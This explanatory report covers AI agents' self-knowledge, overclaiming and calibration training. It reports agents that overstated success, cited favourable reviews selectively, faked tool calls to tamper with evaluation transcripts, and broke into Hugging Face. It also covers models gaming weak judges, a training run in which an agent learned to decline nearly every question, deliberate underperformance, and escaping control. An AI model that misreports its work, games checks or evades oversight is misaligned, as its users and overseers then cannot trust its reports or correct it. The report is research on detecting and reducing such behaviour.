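R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a similar choice. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent days on research questions taken from unpublished papers, and reviewed their own drafts with a subagent and several outside tools. For one of the two papers they wrote, ten rounds of self-review never produced a recommendation to accept. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers. The agents also had the unfavourable reviews, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they emphasised the favourable ones.

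Other false claims may come from poor bookkeeping. For the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 of the numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Such mix-ups could come from carelessness or from a learned preference for impressive numbers. A preference should mostly produce errors that make the result look better, while carelessness should also produce errors that make it look worse.

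According to Inc. Russia, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed it on every paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which makes its lead less convincing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 submissions, that model passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the companies in the same order.

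### Faked records and developers' own tests

The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Neither ignorance nor a careless habit of writing "done" can explain that. But these agents were trying to game an evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how common deliberate misreporting is in ordinary work.

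Developers also test for false reports of success. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI had earlier attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were misleading in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have finished.

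The companies make broader claims when announcing later models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model and says users can delegate to it with more confidence. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A model could improve on such measures overall and still often present unfinished work as finished. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned in use than he expected from their system cards. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks.

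### Which false reports better incentives could correct

An agent doesn't need to know its own abilities to report accurately which files it opened, whether a script failed or how many runs it chose from. These facts are in the record of its work, so a scorer with access to that record could reward accurate reports with little effort. In the claim-or-hedge model, this would bring the detection rate close to 1, provided that software outside the agent's control keeps the record. The scoring would also have to penalize needless disclaimers. Otherwise an agent could avoid overclaiming by writing "some files may remain unread" every time, and the user couldn't tell whether it had read them all.

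Some errors can be fixed without better incentives or more self-knowledge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest filling in the numbers in reports directly from the result files, which they think would remove most of the misplaced numbers they found. The software that runs an agent could also attach to every review a list of unopened files, including those assigned to subagents.

Incentives help less with claims that the work is correct. The agent that logged itself out and GPT-6 Astra, which set the limit too low, both had to recognize a failure that produced no error message. Stricter scoring can teach such an agent to hedge more often, but not which results to hedge about. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates after a repair barely distinguished successes from failures, so an agent that loses points for false claims might just doubt its good and bad repairs equally. To report accurately,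 it would have to get better at finding its own mistakes.

A single sentence can contain both kinds of claim, as when an agent writes "I reviewed every file and found no other defects". Readers can confirm the first half from the record, but not the second. Agents in OverclaimBench failed to report a planted defect 16.8% of the time even when they had read all the evidence for it.

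## Whether selection can produce accurate self-assessment

Besides changing how an agent words its reports, training might make it better at telling which tasks it can do, because that ability can raise its score a lot. Suppose an agent can solve half the tasks it receives. A solved task earns 10 points, a failed attempt loses 10, and handing the task to a stronger model earns 2. An agent that attempts everything averages 0 points per task, and one that hands everything over averages 2. An agent that knows which tasks it can solve attempts those and hands over the rest, averaging 6.

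The advantage depends on whether failure is penalized and help is available. If failed attempts lose no points, attempting everything earns 5 points per task, and knowing which tasks are solvable adds only 1 point. If handing over a task also earned nothing, that knowledge would add nothing. Several groups have trained agents in conditions where the knowledge raises their scores, mostly on factual questions that the agent can answer directly, look up or decline.

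### Learning when to use a tool

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained small Qwen models to answer questions with the help of a search tool and Python programs. The only reward was 1 point for a correct final answer. Such a reward gives little information about which steps helped, so ordinary training also reinforces needless searches in successful attempts. Kumar and colleagues added a critic, a small extra output that estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each use of a tool. Each step's credit depends on how much it changed that estimate. A useful search raises the estimate, a misread result lowers it, and a needless search leaves it roughly where it was.

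The larger model, with 7 billion weights, learned to use tools selectively. On questions that the original model could sometimes answer unaided, it used a tool 38.6% of the time, while a model trained with the best rival method did so 82.6% of the time. It also answered more of these questions correctly (87.0% against 77.2%). On questions that the original model never answered unaided, it used a tool 97.8% of the time. Training did not penalize searching, but searching has its own drawback because irrelevant results can mislead a model.

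The critic separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.93, but it could have achieved much of this by recognizing which test set a question came from. The original model could answer 97% of the school mathematics questions without tools but only 7% of the hardest search questions. If the five test sets were pooled in equal numbers, a critic that recognized only the set would reach an AUROC of about 0.87. The tool-use figures are better evidence because they come from the three search sets alone, and no rule based only on the set could skip so many needless searches and so few necessary ones.

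The model may still have learned mainly which facts are widely known, which would be similar for any model. In one illustration, the critic gave the same question a 71% chance in the larger model, which already knew part of the answer, and 32% in the smaller one. Self-specific knowledge would produce this kind of difference, but this is a single example. The trained model also acts on its limits but never reports them, so it meets at most half of the definition of explicit self-awareness.

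Another approach, used in *MASH* (also titled *Pay-per-search models are Abstention Models*), is to reward correct answers and penalize each search. The model should then search only when it can't answer unaided. When no search tool is available, its attempt to search can serve as an "I don't know", even though it never practised abstaining in training. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) has the model try each question with and without tools. Training reinforces a correct unaided answer if there is one, and otherwise the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls.

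### Learning when to decline

Rewarding only correct answers tends to make models decline to answer much less often, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong scoring would predict. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this with questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted from the searchable documents. A Qwen model declined to answer 47% of them before training. After 100 steps of training on questions that all had answers, it declined 3–14%, depending on the run.

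*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. Under this scoring, declining is above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The scores therefore carry information about that model's chances of answering that question correctly, even though nobody told the model its chances.

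The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents to consult, averaged over four question sets. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Declining scored like an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Declining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

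If the last model had declined half the questions at random, it would have been right on about 37% of the rest. It was right on 60% of those it answered, so it had learned, at least roughly, which questions to decline. On a question set called CRAG, with documents supplied, the same training cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Rewards for declining can also teach an agent to decline almost everything. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a search agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. After training, the agent declined 99.9% of questions. One likely reason is that their training method compares attempts with one another and rescales the differences. If one attempt declines and all the others give wrong answers, declining counts as the best attempt, however small its reward.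 Once the agent declines everything, it produces no correct answers for training to reinforce.

This collapse did not happen when the agent first learned to search by imitating a stronger model, so Zhang and colleagues could compare fixed rewards with one that varied by question. They measured an earlier version's success rate p on each training question and set the basic reward for declining at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than declining once the chance of success is above about 25%. They also adjusted the basic reward when the agent declined too often or too rarely overall.

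With this setting the agent declined 19.2% of questions, up from 1.2% without a reward for declining. Its accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, whereas declining that many at random would have lowered it by about 10 points. Tying the reward to the question helped less than one might expect. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the agent declined 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. With a question-specific reward, it declined a similar 22.5% and got 50.9% right. *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model can solve from its attempts during training instead of using the earlier measurements. On questions it judges solvable, it penalizes declining as much as a wrong answer.

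### Selecting for results alone

In these experiments, knowing its limits raised an agent's score, but *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) examined a search in which the accuracy of an agent's reports had no effect on its score. The search used the word game Contexto, which hides a target word and ranks every guess by how similarly people use the guess and the target. The target itself has rank 1. Because the ranks are exact, the researchers could check every prediction the model made about its guesses.

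A language model proposed candidates, each with a category and three words. The search kept the five candidates whose best word ranked highest, and the model modified or combined them to make the next generation. This continued for up to 50 generations. With each proposal, the model stated the chance that its word would rank in the top 100. In one game, where the hidden word was "fever", the model gave an 80% chance to a proposal whose best rank was 5,053.

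Pan and colleagues collected 12,249 self-reports and could grade 11,976 of them. The table covers the three models that ran the evolutionary search. Its last two columns show medians across runs.

| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Overstated by a factor of | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.655 | 0.363 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.717 | 0.652 |
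| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.625 | 0.594 |

Gemma was best at telling good guesses from bad ones, yet it had the worst calibration.

Under the breeder's equation, selection can make the reports more accurate only if survivors report more accurately than discarded candidates and their offspring inherit some of that accuracy. The data showed no evidence of either condition. Across 1,214 rounds of selection, the error in the stated probability was 0.039 higher for survivors than for comparable discarded candidates, which could easily be chance (p = 0.713). Across 1,018 pairs of parents and offspring, the correlation between their errors was −0.023 (p = 0.524). With that many pairs, a correlation much above 0.1 would probably have been visible, so weak inheritance remains possible but strong inheritance is unlikely. A coarser measure, whether the model predicted the right band of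 ranks, also showed no effect.

Selection improved the search. On one target word, the search found the answer in all five runs when it kept the best candidates, and in one of five when it kept candidates at random. The accuracy of the reports did not detectably change under either rule.

There are two reasons not to expect selection to make the reports more accurate. First, the model's weights never changed, so the same model, with the same habits of stating confidence, wrote every report in a run. The most accurate reports would have been accurate only by luck, which their offspring could not inherit. Second, offspring inherited only text: the parent's category, its words and its explanation for choosing them. Even the explanation had little influence. When Pan and colleagues replayed 754 steps and replaced it with an unrelated explanation, filler or nothing, the next guesses did not get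 detectably better or worse.

Fitness also depended only on the best rank among a candidate's words, not on the report, so a candidate gained nothing by accurately predicting that a guess would be bad. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and can score the report, so the experiment doesn't show what effect it would have. The experiment does suggest that developers who use automated search to improve an agent's instructions or code shouldn't expect its self-assessment to improve as a side effect.

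### Earning more by accepting less

An agent can also learn from its own results within a single session, without any selection. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A successful program paid $1, a failed one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Before deciding on each contract, the model saw the results of those it had already accepted. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such series.

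The average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

so accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it went along, accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose, but its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, though their discrimination improved only slightly. Every model still predicted that it would succeed on more than half of the tasks.

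A model can earn more without learning anything new about its abilities if its estimates already contain information it hasn't used. Agent A, for example, states 0.8 for tasks it can solve and 0.7 for tasks it can't. If it accepts every contract to which it gives a better than even chance, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it raises the threshold to 75%, it accepts only the solvable ones and earns the maximum, even though its estimates haven't changed. Agent B, which gives every task the same number, can't profit at any threshold.

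The models' higher profits therefore show that they had some ability to tell the tasks apart, but not that this ability grew. They had mostly learned to be cautious. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' acceptance rate fell much more than their stated probabilities of success, and attribute this to risk aversion. Each model's decisions were roughly rational given its attitude to risk and its own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

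Selection over many rounds of training could make agents more cautious without making their self-assessments more accurate. If training penalizes failures more heavily, agents that attempt fewer tasks will score better, and a developer may see fewer failures and conclude that the agents know their abilities better. To test this, the developer would have to check whether the agents' estimates of their chances of success distinguish successes from failures better than before.

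### A reward for stating one's true chances

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state accurate probabilities by making them part of the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

which is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

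p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest, at p², when the model reports its true chance. At p = 0.3, reporting 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns −0.27. The claim-or-hedge agent drifts toward always claiming or always hedging, but this model's best report can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

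Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If the reward covered only the accuracy of the stated confidence, a model could give an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Adding a point for correctness fixes this for squared error but not for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 on average, while an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

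Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions, each with up to ten paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared training on their reward with ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers, and with a separate classifier that learned to predict when the model trained the ordinary way was right. The right half of the table shows average results on six other sets of questions, on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

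| Method | Accuracy (trained task) | AUROC (trained task) | ECE (trained task) | Accuracy (other tasks) | AUROC (other tasks) | ECE (other tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
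| Reward for accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's expected calibration error equalled its error rate on both kinds of task, as would happen if the model's stated confidence were always near 100%. The new reward removed almost all of the calibration error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy.

Lowering every estimate equally could have produced part of this result, but not the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, because a uniform reduction leaves AUROC unchanged. On the trained task, the model may only have noticed when a paragraph was missing, which any reader of the input could do. But AUROC was nearly as high on the other tasks, which had no missing paragraphs. This is the best sign that the training taught the model something general about when its answers are likely to be wrong.

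The improvement was less clear when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. The model's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other tasks, compared with 0.78 and 0.55 for the separate classifier. Calibration outside the training tasks also remained poor in absolute terms. The average error was 0.21, and the probabilities the model gave to contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 1.

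Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the specially trained model from doing so, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. They suggest, but didn't test, that the training may generalize because the model's accuracy keeps improving as it learns, so it can't settle on fixed confidence numbers.

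### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, rewarded models for accurate predictions about their own behaviour more generally, using nine kinds of question. Some were about whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer, others were about how often its response would contain some feature, and one was about how likely it was to answer correctly.

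Even recent models made simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. Adding a misleading statement to a mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. It had reasoned that using them was the standard approach, which is how one would predict what programmers in general would do.

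A model can answer many of these questions well without self-knowledge. If it changes its answer on only 5% of problems, it can be 95% accurate by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a fixed guess based on its own average behaviour.

The researchers generated training questions from about 100 datasets, recorded what each model did, and rewarded the model for predicting it correctly. Reinforcement learning improved the overall scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and also helped smaller and larger Qwen models. Training on one kind of question often improved performance on others, though unevenly. Training models to imitate correct predictions did not reliably improve performance on other kinds of question. The researchers also trained models on long conversations, where the model had to predict how a change partway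 through would affect its later behavior. This improved the scores of Llama and GPT-OSS on short questions but lowered Qwen's.

The researchers then used Binder and colleagues' test for self-knowledge, in which models also predict each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage at predicting themselves on one kind of question, but the pattern wasn't consistent. Binder and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage when models predicted properties of their own next answer.

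Rewarding accurate self-prediction makes it more accurate. But the training doesn't require the model to use information about itself, and general knowledge of how language models behave may be easier to learn. Zeng and colleagues don't establish what the models relied on. The results also depend on the comparison model, because a much more capable model might predict another model's behavior better than that model can, even if that model has some private information about itself.

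### Separate rewards for honesty

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from task performance. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model first does a task and then writes a "confession", listing what the instructions required and whether it complied. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the task score, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

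They argue that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn that second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming test honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer. Training on the task score then favours cheating. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool, accepting a false denial half the time. But if the model can point to the line where it cheated, and the judge confirms the cheating more than half the time, admitting it earns more than denying it.

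An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at catching its failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In later tests on other kinds of misconduct, training made models much more likely to state plainly that they had broken an instruction than to express doubt about it. Training seemed to have the opposite effect in a test of deliberate underperformance, but most of those cases were borderline because the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not why.

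The argument works less well when a model doesn't know that it failed. Barak and colleagues report that models were less likely to confess when they had broken an instruction because they were confused. One would expect this if the training makes models more willing to report what they know but doesn't help them find their mistakes. Such training could help with the skipped files and failed scripts described earlier, where the record contained the truth, but it would do little for the browser agent that logged itself out.

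False denials also remain hard to check. When an agent admits a fault, the judge knows where to look, but to verify "I found no problems", the judge has to examine all of the work. If the judge rarely finds hidden faults, training will reward agents for denying them, much as it rewards false claims of success.

### When the report becomes a target

In Pan and colleagues' search, the stated confidence had no effect on which candidates survived, so the model gained nothing by stating a particular number. They argue that if the search had selected for accurate confidence, the number would have been a product of that selection rather than independent evidence about the model. The same objection applies to rewarding reports. Rewards can also make reports less accurate. Leng and colleagues' models were trained with a reward model that gave higher scores to high confidence, and they learned to state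 high confidence regardless of accuracy.

A report can stay informative even when selection targets it. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, reporting the true probability gives the highest expected reward, so stronger selection should make the report more informative. Weather forecasters whose pay depended on a proper scoring rule would likewise have a reason to forecast honestly. The benefit to users depends on whether the score measures what they care about.

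Suppose an agent's repairs pass the automated tests 70% of the time but work only 40% of the time. If training treats passing the tests as success, a stated confidence of 70% earns the most reward. The agent's reports would look perfectly calibrated in training, but a user who read them as the chance that a repair works would greatly overestimate it. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the gap or intend to exploit it.

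Pan and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. One is to hide the grading of the report from the model. That could stop a model from adjusting its reports during a search, but it wouldn't be enough in reinforcement learning, where the scores change the weights even when they are hidden. Any flaw in the grading would still shape the model's reports.

The other remedy is to grade reports on separate proposals that play no part in selection. This is more promising, provided the grading is also better. In the repair example, fresh tasks graded with the same tests would again give a success rate of 70%. Engineers who thoroughly examined a sample of the repairs would find that 40% worked, and the difference would show how far the reports had come to predict whether repairs pass the tests rather than whether they work.

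Held-out grading also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers train ten versions and release the one that does best on the engineers' sample, they have selected partly for the sample's quirks and for lucky results, so they would need new tasks for the next comparison. The sample can still be small, because measuring the reports takes far fewer scores than the thousands that training requires.

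### Self-knowledge or a rule for lowering estimates

Even with a perfect scoring method, selection may get no further than a simple rule. Damani and colleagues' formula gives the value of each further step. Suppose an agent meets four kinds of task equally often. Two look easy to any observer, and the agent's chances of success on them are 90% and 50%. The other two look hard, and its chances are 50% and 10%. In each pair, this particular agent does better than appearances suggest on one kind and worse on the other.

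| What the agent states | Average reward | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.09 | |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 70% if the task looks easy, 30% if it looks hard | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Its true chance on each kind of task | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Two thirds of the available gain comes from lowering every estimate by the same amount, which is enough to make the agent perfectly calibrated. The rest comes from giving higher estimates to the tasks it is more likely to complete. In general, an agent that knows its chance of success on each task gains more than one that always states its average chance. The difference equals the variance of its chances across tasks, so it is zero if all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

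The gain in the last row comes from self-specific knowledge, and it shrinks quickly as the agent's chances get closer to what a task's appearance suggests. If the two differed by only 5 percentage points instead of 20, the gain would be 0.0025. Training on tasks like Blandfort and Pawar's exam subjects, where models mostly share the same strengths and weaknesses, would reward a good general sense of difficulty but add almost no reward for self-specific knowledge.

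Selection should therefore favour self-specific knowledge most when similar-looking tasks have very different outcomes for a given agent. Developers could choose training tasks that some models solve and others of similar ability fail. On one of the two example tasks from *Blind Spots*, a small and a large model gave the same estimate but had opposite results, which suggests that such tasks exist.

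Changing an agent's abilities during training should help too. An agent with fixed abilities can learn a separate estimate of its success rate for each kind of task. That stops working if the agent has a search tool in some sessions but not others, or if its skills improve while it is learning to assess them. It then needs something closer to a representation of what it can currently do, or a habit of checking its recent results.

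Explicit self-awareness also requires the agent to use the same representation to decide and to report. An agent that only has to state probabilities can learn a rule just for that. If it also has to choose when to search, how long to test and when to hand the task over, a single estimate for all of these may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each. This is a conjecture, and reinforcement learning could equally well produce a collection of unconnected habits, like those Greenblatt described.

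Researchers could test this by rewarding an agent only for accurate probabilities and then, without further practice, letting it choose which tasks to hand over. If estimation and delegation share a representation, the agent should hand over more of the tasks it would fail and keep more of those it would solve. Researchers could then train it to do one kind of repair much better, without asking it for any estimates during that training. An agent that represents its own ability should raise its estimates for those repairs and keep more of them, while one that had learned how hard repairs usually look would give the same estimates as before.

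## Whether agents that know their limits would be safer

If training can teach agents to predict which tasks they will fail, developers have to decide whether they want agents to have that ability. It could help an agent working for a well-meaning user avoid mistakes, but it could also help an agent with a harmful aim avoid failed attempts that would expose it.

### Stopping before doing damage

Suppose a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access to a building for a delivery, without making clear which Alice Smith. If the agent goes ahead without asking, which would take the user a minute to answer, it may let a stranger in. This example is from *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models on 144 requests that were harmless in themselves but left out something important. Language models simulated the tools, such as bank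 accounts and door locks, and scored each agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

The loss of helpfulness is small partly because of open-weight models that hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points on safety and lost about 0.10 on helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But every scenario contained a risk, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make agents abandon ordinary work. The experiment is also better evidence of caution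 than of self-knowledge, since an agent can stop whenever a request is unclear without estimating its chances of success.

Agents in ordinary use already ask some questions. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*, Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks roughly twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. That difference may exist only because complex requests leave out more details.

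An agent that keeps working on a hopeless task can still do harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this persistence among the causes of the July 2026 break-in. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task. An accurate estimate of their chances might have given them a reason to stop, if training had made stopping an acceptable result.

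Estimates can also help people decide what to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the choice as whether to act, verify or defer. Kaddour and colleagues suggest accepting repairs with high estimates automatically and sending the rest to human reviewers, but in their own results, ordinary AI reviewers gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success. Reviewers looking for bugs rated 45% that highly, at more than twice the cost. The three models' average success rate was 28%, so a customer who accepted every repair rated 70% or higher would let through about 52 broken repairs for every 100 attempted, or 32 with the bug-hunting reviewers.

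### Recognizing a problem without stopping

Knowing its limits doesn't make an agent safer if it carries on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested this by changing ordinary tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such command-line tasks. It handled only 26 correctly, meaning that it stopped by the agreed procedure, gave the right reason and did not make up a result.

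These tasks test whether an agent notices that a job is impossible for anyone, which is easier to define than whether the job is beyond this particular agent. An agent that notices a job is impossible but keeps going could well do the same when it notices that a job is beyond its own abilities.

Chen and colleagues then left the model unchanged and used automated search to improve its instructions and the software around it. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, the score on the 64 tasks rose from 45%, measured in a rerun of the starting version, to 94%. A similar search on customer-service tasks raised the score from 42% to 61%, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks. On those, the agent handled 8 of 32 impossible tasks correctly, the same as before the search, and completed 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19. When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks,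 the agent handled 10 of the impossible tasks correctly and completed 19 of the feasible ones. With one attempt per task, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance, but the drop from 19 to 9 is less likely to be.

The hardest obstacles were those that became apparent only during the work. The new customer-service tasks included 11 of these, and no version of the agent handled any correctly, even by a looser standard that didn't require the right reason. This weakness is serious because an agent that has already started is the most likely to leave something half changed.

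### When failed attempts limit the harm

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, consider agents pursuing harmful goals. Of two equally capable agents of this kind, the one that knows its limits is more dangerous, because an agent that can't judge its own abilities will attempt some things it can't do, and each failure gives people a chance to intervene. If someone uses an agent for a cyberattack, each failed action may alert the defenders. If an agent tries to escape its developers' control and fails, the developers may notice and shut it down.

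In their later paper, Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-assessment limits the current risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, but they warn that calibration could improve rapidly. The 2025 models were only weakly able to distinguish tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail, but even this ability raised their estimated risk above that of a model with no self-knowledge. These estimates are rough because they are based on success at short Python tasks, which takes different skills from evading oversight.

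A model also has to know what it can do if it is to underperform deliberately on a test without arousing suspicion, because aiming for a particular score requires knowing which questions it would otherwise get right. An overconfident model would tend to score well below its target, which testers might notice.

*Capability self knowledge as an alignment property*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model isn't safer for not knowing its abilities, because it will still use them and no one, including the model, can anticipate how. OpenAI's agents fit this description fairly well, since they did damage while pursuing tasks they had little chance of solving. But better self-knowledge makes a model more predictable to its developers only if they can find out what it knows. A model that knew its limits but misreported them could choose tasks it was likely to complete, while its developers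 remained as uncertain as before about what it could do.

### Estimates at face value and corrected estimates

How much protection overconfidence gives depends on who uses the estimates. Barkan and colleagues treat each task as a contract that pays r for success and costs c for failure. With a probability of success p, the average profit is

pr − (1 − p)c

which is above zero when p is greater than c/(r + c). In this analysis the models only supplied estimates, and a fixed rule accepted or declined each contract, unlike in the nine-contract experiment, where the models decided for themselves.

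In the first case, the rule uses the estimates without adjustment, as an agent acting alone on its own beliefs would. In the second, someone who knows the model's record corrects for its overconfidence by choosing the threshold that would earn the most.

Suppose an agent states a 0.9 chance of success on tasks that it solves 60% of the time and a 0.7 chance on tasks that it solves 20% of the time. It gains 1 point for a success and loses 1 point for a failure, so a task is worth attempting if the true chance of success is above 0.5. On average, the agent gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per task of the first kind and loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per task of the second. If it acts on its own estimates, it attempts both kinds, because both estimates are above 0.5. Someone who knew its past success rates would read 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.7 as 0.2, and have it attempt only the first kind.

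| Basis for the decision | Tasks attempted | Average profit per task offered |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at face value | Both kinds | −0.20 |
| Estimates corrected from the record | First kind only | +0.10 |
| Corrected estimates from an agent that always states 0.8 | None | 0 |

The agent in the last row is just as overconfident on average but, like Agent B, can't profit at any threshold. So discrimination is valuable even when calibration is poor.

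GPT-4.1 showed a similar difference on the Python tasks when half were solvable and the stakes were equal. Taken at face value, its estimates were so overconfident that the rule accepted every contract and made no profit. With the best threshold, an estimate of 0.97, it earned about 0.1 per contract, out of a possible 0.5.

Correcting estimates helps only over a limited range. In the example, neither kind of task would be worth attempting if the penalty for failure were 2, and both would be if it were 0.2. Barkan and colleagues similarly found that, even with corrected estimates, models did better than chance only when the share of solvable tasks was neither very high nor very low.

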